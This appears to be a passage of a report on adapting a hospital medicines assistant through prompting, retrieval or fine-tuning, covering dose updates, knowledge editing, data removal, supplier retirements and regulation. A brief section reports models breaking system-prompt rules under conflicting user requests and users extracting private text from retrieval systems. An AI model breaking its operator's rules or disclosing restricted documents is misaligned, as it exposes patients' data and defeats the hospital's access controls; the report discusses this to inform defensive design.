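The assistant therefore combines a strong general model with a system prompt, the hospital's rules and some ordinary software. None of the diagnosed failures clearly needs fine-tuning. MedGemma is a reasonable candidate if patient data must stay in the building, since *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that it did only slightly worse on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size. Those tests did not cover the hospital's list of prior behaviours, so MedGemma would still have to pass the regression test.

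If the hospital considers a fine-tuned model, it should copy Buskila's design and test both models with and without the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that fine-tuning raises accuracy without the rules from 35 to 50 percent, but accuracy with them only from 90 to 91. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 15-point gain. Staff would always use the assistant with the rules, so the hospital should weigh a 1-point gain against any refusals or abstentions the model lost in training.

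## Correcting, updating and replacing an adapted system

Suppose the hospital's committee lowers the tramadol maximum on general wards from 300 mg to 200 mg per 24 hours. The medicines assistant must stop giving 300 mg as the maximum, and the chief pharmacist needs evidence that it has. How hard this is depends mainly on where the old number is stored.

### One changed dose

The table compares three versions of the assistant. One has the whole rulebook in its prompt, one searches the rulebook, and one answers from fine-tuned weights. The times are invented.

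| | Rules in the prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replace rule 12.3 in the system prompt | Replace the passage and remove the old one from both indexes | Correct the training examples and retrain |
| Time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Proof | The new text is in the input, and test questions give 200 mg | The log shows only the new passage, and test questions give 200 mg | Test questions in many wordings |
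| What else may have changed | Probably little | Which passages the search returns for related questions | Any answer, including refusals and abstentions |

The training may be quick. AWS News Feed (2026) reports that a small example job on one of Amazon's models took 1.5 hours and cost $2.18. Repeating the release procedure takes most of the three days. Until the new version passes, software would have to block every answer about tramadol.

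The old number may also remain outside rule 12.3, in a worked example, a ward protocol, a saved answer or the answer key for the tests. A conversation that a nurse began on Monday still has 300 mg in its earlier messages, so the hospital should end open conversations when a rule changes.

Changing one rule can alter limits in other chapters. Rule 31.4 halves the maximum dose for patients with poor kidney function, so when the general maximum for tramadol falls from 300 mg to 200 mg, their limit falls from 150 mg to 100 mg, even though the text of rule 31.4 stays the same. A model that memorised the 150 mg limit in training may keep stating it.

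The hospital should replace the old rule rather than add a correction to it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model given an outdated text often repeated the outdated fact even when the correction was in the same input. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites an earlier study in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the search also returned the current ones. The hospital needs the old version for its records, but can keep it in an archive the assistant does not search.

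A model can also recognise that a recommendation has changed but leave out part of the change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines, 152 of them to doses or schedules. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the current recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 percent of cases and was clinically correct in 91.6 percent, but included every relevant part of the change in only 77.9 percent.

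Some omissions were harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Telling that model to prioritize the new guideline cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. Every model in the main comparison was given the old recommendation, so the study does not show how much removing it would help. Lowering the maximum from 300 to 200 is also a simpler change than many guideline revisions. If the committee had lowered it only for patients over 75, the hospital would need to test the system on cases on both sides of that age.

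### When the passage and the weights disagree

A hospital could fine-tune a model on pharmacists' answers and also give it the rules through retrieval. On Tuesday afternoon, the search would return the new rule, but the model's weights would still bias it towards 300 mg. If the assistant then answered 300 mg, the error would not appear in a log of the retrieved passages.

A model given one clear passage usually follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models did so in 94 to 100 percent of cases when the input didn't mention the answer they had learned. To illustrate with invented figures, if the assistant followed the new rule 97 percent of the time and staff asked 200 questions a month about this maximum, about six answers a month would still be wrong.

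Other findings suggest that the rate could be worse on a ward. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which fine-tuned question-answering models relied too much on memorised answers when the passage contradicted them. *Task Matters* (2025) describes later work in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the input. A nurse could introduce the wrong answer by asking, "it's still 300, isn't it?" *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changed models' answers less readily for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. Maximum doses are among the facts that change regularly.

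After each change, the hospital should therefore test the system with questions that mention the old dose. The software check on cited doses would also catch an answer that attributes 300 mg to the new rule 12.3, and training on passages with altered doses would help keep the model from memorizing the old dose.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Researchers have tried to change single facts without retraining the whole model. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) says such an edit should make the model give the new answer without changing its answers to unrelated questions. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to the weights in layers that seem to store the fact. Other methods train the model briefly on the new fact, often with LoRA.

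Even a single edit to a model's weights can make its answers to unrelated questions worse. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single edits with ROME raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.1 to 17.4 on questions that depend on the new fact, but lowered it from 56.7 to 23.4 on unrelated questions. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a test of 5,000 edits in which changes to the weights carried over to related facts less than half the time, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

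Repeated edits can also make a model worse at using documents. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B and then asked about facts that none of the edits had touched. For every question, the search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1 percent after cautious edits with LoRA and 45.4 percent after edits with MEMIT.

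The LoRA edits did not change the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a hospital that checked only that score would have missed the damage. Three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU, while tests of the edits themselves showed perfect success. Although Anand's search results were much more contradictory than those from a well-kept rulebook would be, and the hospital would take more than four years to reach 1,000 edits at a hypothetical 20 rule changes a month, the result is a strong reason not to combine frequent weight edits with retrieval.

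It is also hard to prove that an edit has removed an old fact, such as an outdated drug dose. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where four unedited models gave an outdated answer even though their weights held the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt produced the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. Because a model can hold both answers and the prompt can affect which one it gives, a few correct answers after an edit are weak evidence that the old one is gone.

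### Removing a patient's data

Suppose the hospital discovers that one of its example answers contains a real patient's name and opioid history. If the example is in the system prompt, staff delete it. If it is in the document collection, they delete the passage, its entries in both indexes and any saved copies, then search for the name to confirm that it is gone. In either case, logs and backups may also contain the data.

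Deleting the file does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on the example. The reliable remedy is to retrain the unadapted model without that example. With LoRA, the hospital can go back to the unadapted model immediately and use it until the replacement is ready.

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models reproduced more of it, and that passages were more likely to reappear if they occurred many times in the training data. Making several passes through a small training set also repeats every example. *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) found that the risk depended on which weights the training changed. Training small added adapters carried less risk than training only the model's final layer.

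Researchers are also trying to edit memorised text out of trained models. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out useful checks for such methods, including whether an edit disrupts other text that needs the same words and whether side effects build up over 100 removals. A hospital would need similar checks. Even if an edited model passed them and testers could not get it to produce a patient's history, the history might still be stored in the weights.

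Retrieval systems can also disclose documents. *The Good and The Bad* (2024) showed that users could get systems to reproduce private text from collections of medical conversations and company emails, but also that adding retrieval could reduce how much of its training data a model revealed. The hospital can guard against the first problem simply by not giving the model passages that must stay private.

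### Limiting documents to authorised staff

Suppose a hospital lets only senior pharmacists read the file on an investigation into missing opioids. Retrieval software can check the user's permissions before it searches, so it never gives the model this file when a nurse asks a question. The hospital should test this with an ordinary nurse's account, since someone may have copied part of the file into a document that everyone can read.

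An instruction in the prompt not to reveal the file is a much weaker protection. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, when a system rule conflicted with a user's request, models broke the rule about 15 percent of the time. A prompt that contains the rulebook for all staff should not also contain restricted documents.

Every user of a fine-tuned model draws on everything it learned, so the weights cannot restrict information to particular readers. The hospital could train a LoRA correction on the restricted file and load it only for senior pharmacists, but it would have to test and maintain two versions of the assistant.

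### Reconstructing an answer

Suppose a nurse gives a patient 300 mg of tramadol on the assistant's advice after the dosing rule has changed, and the hospital has to find out why. A retrieval system's log should contain the question, the user's role, the system prompt, the retrieved passages with their dates, the model version, the answer and the results of any software checks. If the retrieved passages include the old rule, somebody failed to remove it. If they include only the new rule, the model misread it or relied on something else.

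When a fine-tuned model answers without retrieving documents, the log contains no source for the dose. The hospital can identify the training run and search its examples for 300 mg, but it usually cannot establish which example produced the answer, and the answer may have come from pretraining instead.

Even a complete log shows what the model received, not how it computed the answer. If the model is asked to explain its answer afterwards, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the real cause. Repeating the question may produce a different answer, and becomes impossible once the supplier has withdrawn the model. The hospital therefore has to record everything at the time. These records will contain patient data, so it must also limit how long it keeps them.

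### Dependence on the supplier

A model fine-tuned on a supplier's service can usually be used only as long as the supplier offers the base model. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI says it will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. A hospital using one of these models would lose it and could not train a replacement on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdowns, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

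Other suppliers follow different schedules. As of June 2026, Microsoft, which sells access to many OpenAI models, planned to run fine-tuned GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than OpenAI. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That was too late for one customer, whose fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down in June. In the Google forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, the customer had asked how to replace it, but no Gemini 3 model could be fine-tuned at the time.

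Anthropic says in its terms only that it "may offer" fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which has since reached end of life on Bedrock. Every Llama model on the list has also been withdrawn or closed to new training, so Amazon's Nova models are the only text models listed that can still be fine-tuned.

AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says a model spends at least six months in a "legacy" state before retirement, during which customers can run their fine-tuned versions but cannot start new training jobs. A hospital that had fine-tuned such a model on its doses could keep using it during this period but could not retrain it when the committee changed a dose.

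With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep its own copy. Amazon will stop hosting Llama 3.1 and 3.3 on 30 March 2027, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run and fine-tune them elsewhere. A hospital can also rent computing power without depending on one company's model. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss.

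A hospital that owns its system also has to secure and maintain it, and an old model may fall far behind newer ones. Thomson Reuters took on this work when it trained Thomson, but a hospital has much less to spend. For most hospitals, the main benefit of ownership would be the freedom to replace the model when a successor has passed its tests, rather than on a date the supplier chose.

### When the model underneath changes

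Prompts and document collections can be reused when a model is retired, but the complete assistant still needs retesting. A developer's blog post, *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, notes that instructions and examples that suit one model may need rewriting for its successor. According to Microsoft guidance reported by news.baeke.info (2026), a new model can silently change the format of answers and how the system uses tools, and tests before launch can miss these changes.

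The hospital should run the domain and regression tests on both models while the old one is still available, then try the new one on a single ward. With the same prompt, the new model may abstain more often or follow a nurse's mistaken dose more readily. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes more work because a LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so the hospital can reuse the training examples but has to train again.

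Retrieval can also depend on a supplier's embedding model for its search. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so if the supplier withdraws the model, the hospital has to recalculate the vector for every passage and retest the search. Microsoft's schedule lists 15 April 2027 as the retirement date for three OpenAI embedding models.

Suppliers can also withdraw tools used with a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's stored prompts and testing platform. The hospital should keep its prompts, test questions and answer keys in its own files.

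### EU and US rules

Unlike prompting or retrieval, fine-tuning can make a company a provider of a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, with duties such as documenting how the model was trained. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the company cannot find or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model counts as posing systemic risk.

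A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, this gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 3.5 × 10²³. If the hospital trains that model on 3,000 examples of 500 tokens each, three times over, it uses about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is roughly 1/400,000 of the amount that would make the hospital a provider of a general-purpose model. Prompting and retrieval involve no training, so they do not count towards the threshold.

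The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend instead on how a system is used. A bank that adapts a general assistant to assess people's creditworthiness can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it only wrote a system prompt. An organisation that substantially modifies an existing high-risk system can also become its provider, whichever method it uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

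In the United States, a manufacturer of software that counts as a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

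The plans allow any method, but some changes are easier to describe in advance. "Replace a dose with the committee's new dose, then run these tests" is fairly precise, but retraining is harder to specify because its effect on refusals can vary with the random seed. Some software for health professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Retrieval helps to meet that condition because the nurse can review the retrieved rule, which isn't possible when the dose comes from the model's weights.

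### Who answers for a wrong dose

A patient harmed by a wrong dose will usually seek compensation from the hospital first, whichever method it used to adapt the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The method matters more when the hospital tries to recover its losses from someone else.

| Arrangement | What the hospital controls | What it might hold a supplier to |
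|---|---|---|
| Prompting or retrieval with a supplier's model | The rules, instructions, search and checks | The contract for the model |
| Fine-tuning on a supplier's service | The examples, tests and decision to release | The contract, though it may be hard to show whether the examples or the base model caused the error |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned in the hospital | Almost everything | Usually little, since licences tend to disclaim liability |
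| A finished clinical product | The choice of product, its local rules and staff supervision | The contract, and the law on defective products |

The contract may cover only a small part of what a serious overdose could cost a hospital. Anthropic's terms provide its beta services "as-is" and cap its liability for them at the lesser of $1,000 and the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software manufacturers can be liable for defects that cause injury, and an organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability for the modified version. A hospital that fine-tunes a bought product should therefore ask whether the vendor will still accept responsibility for it.
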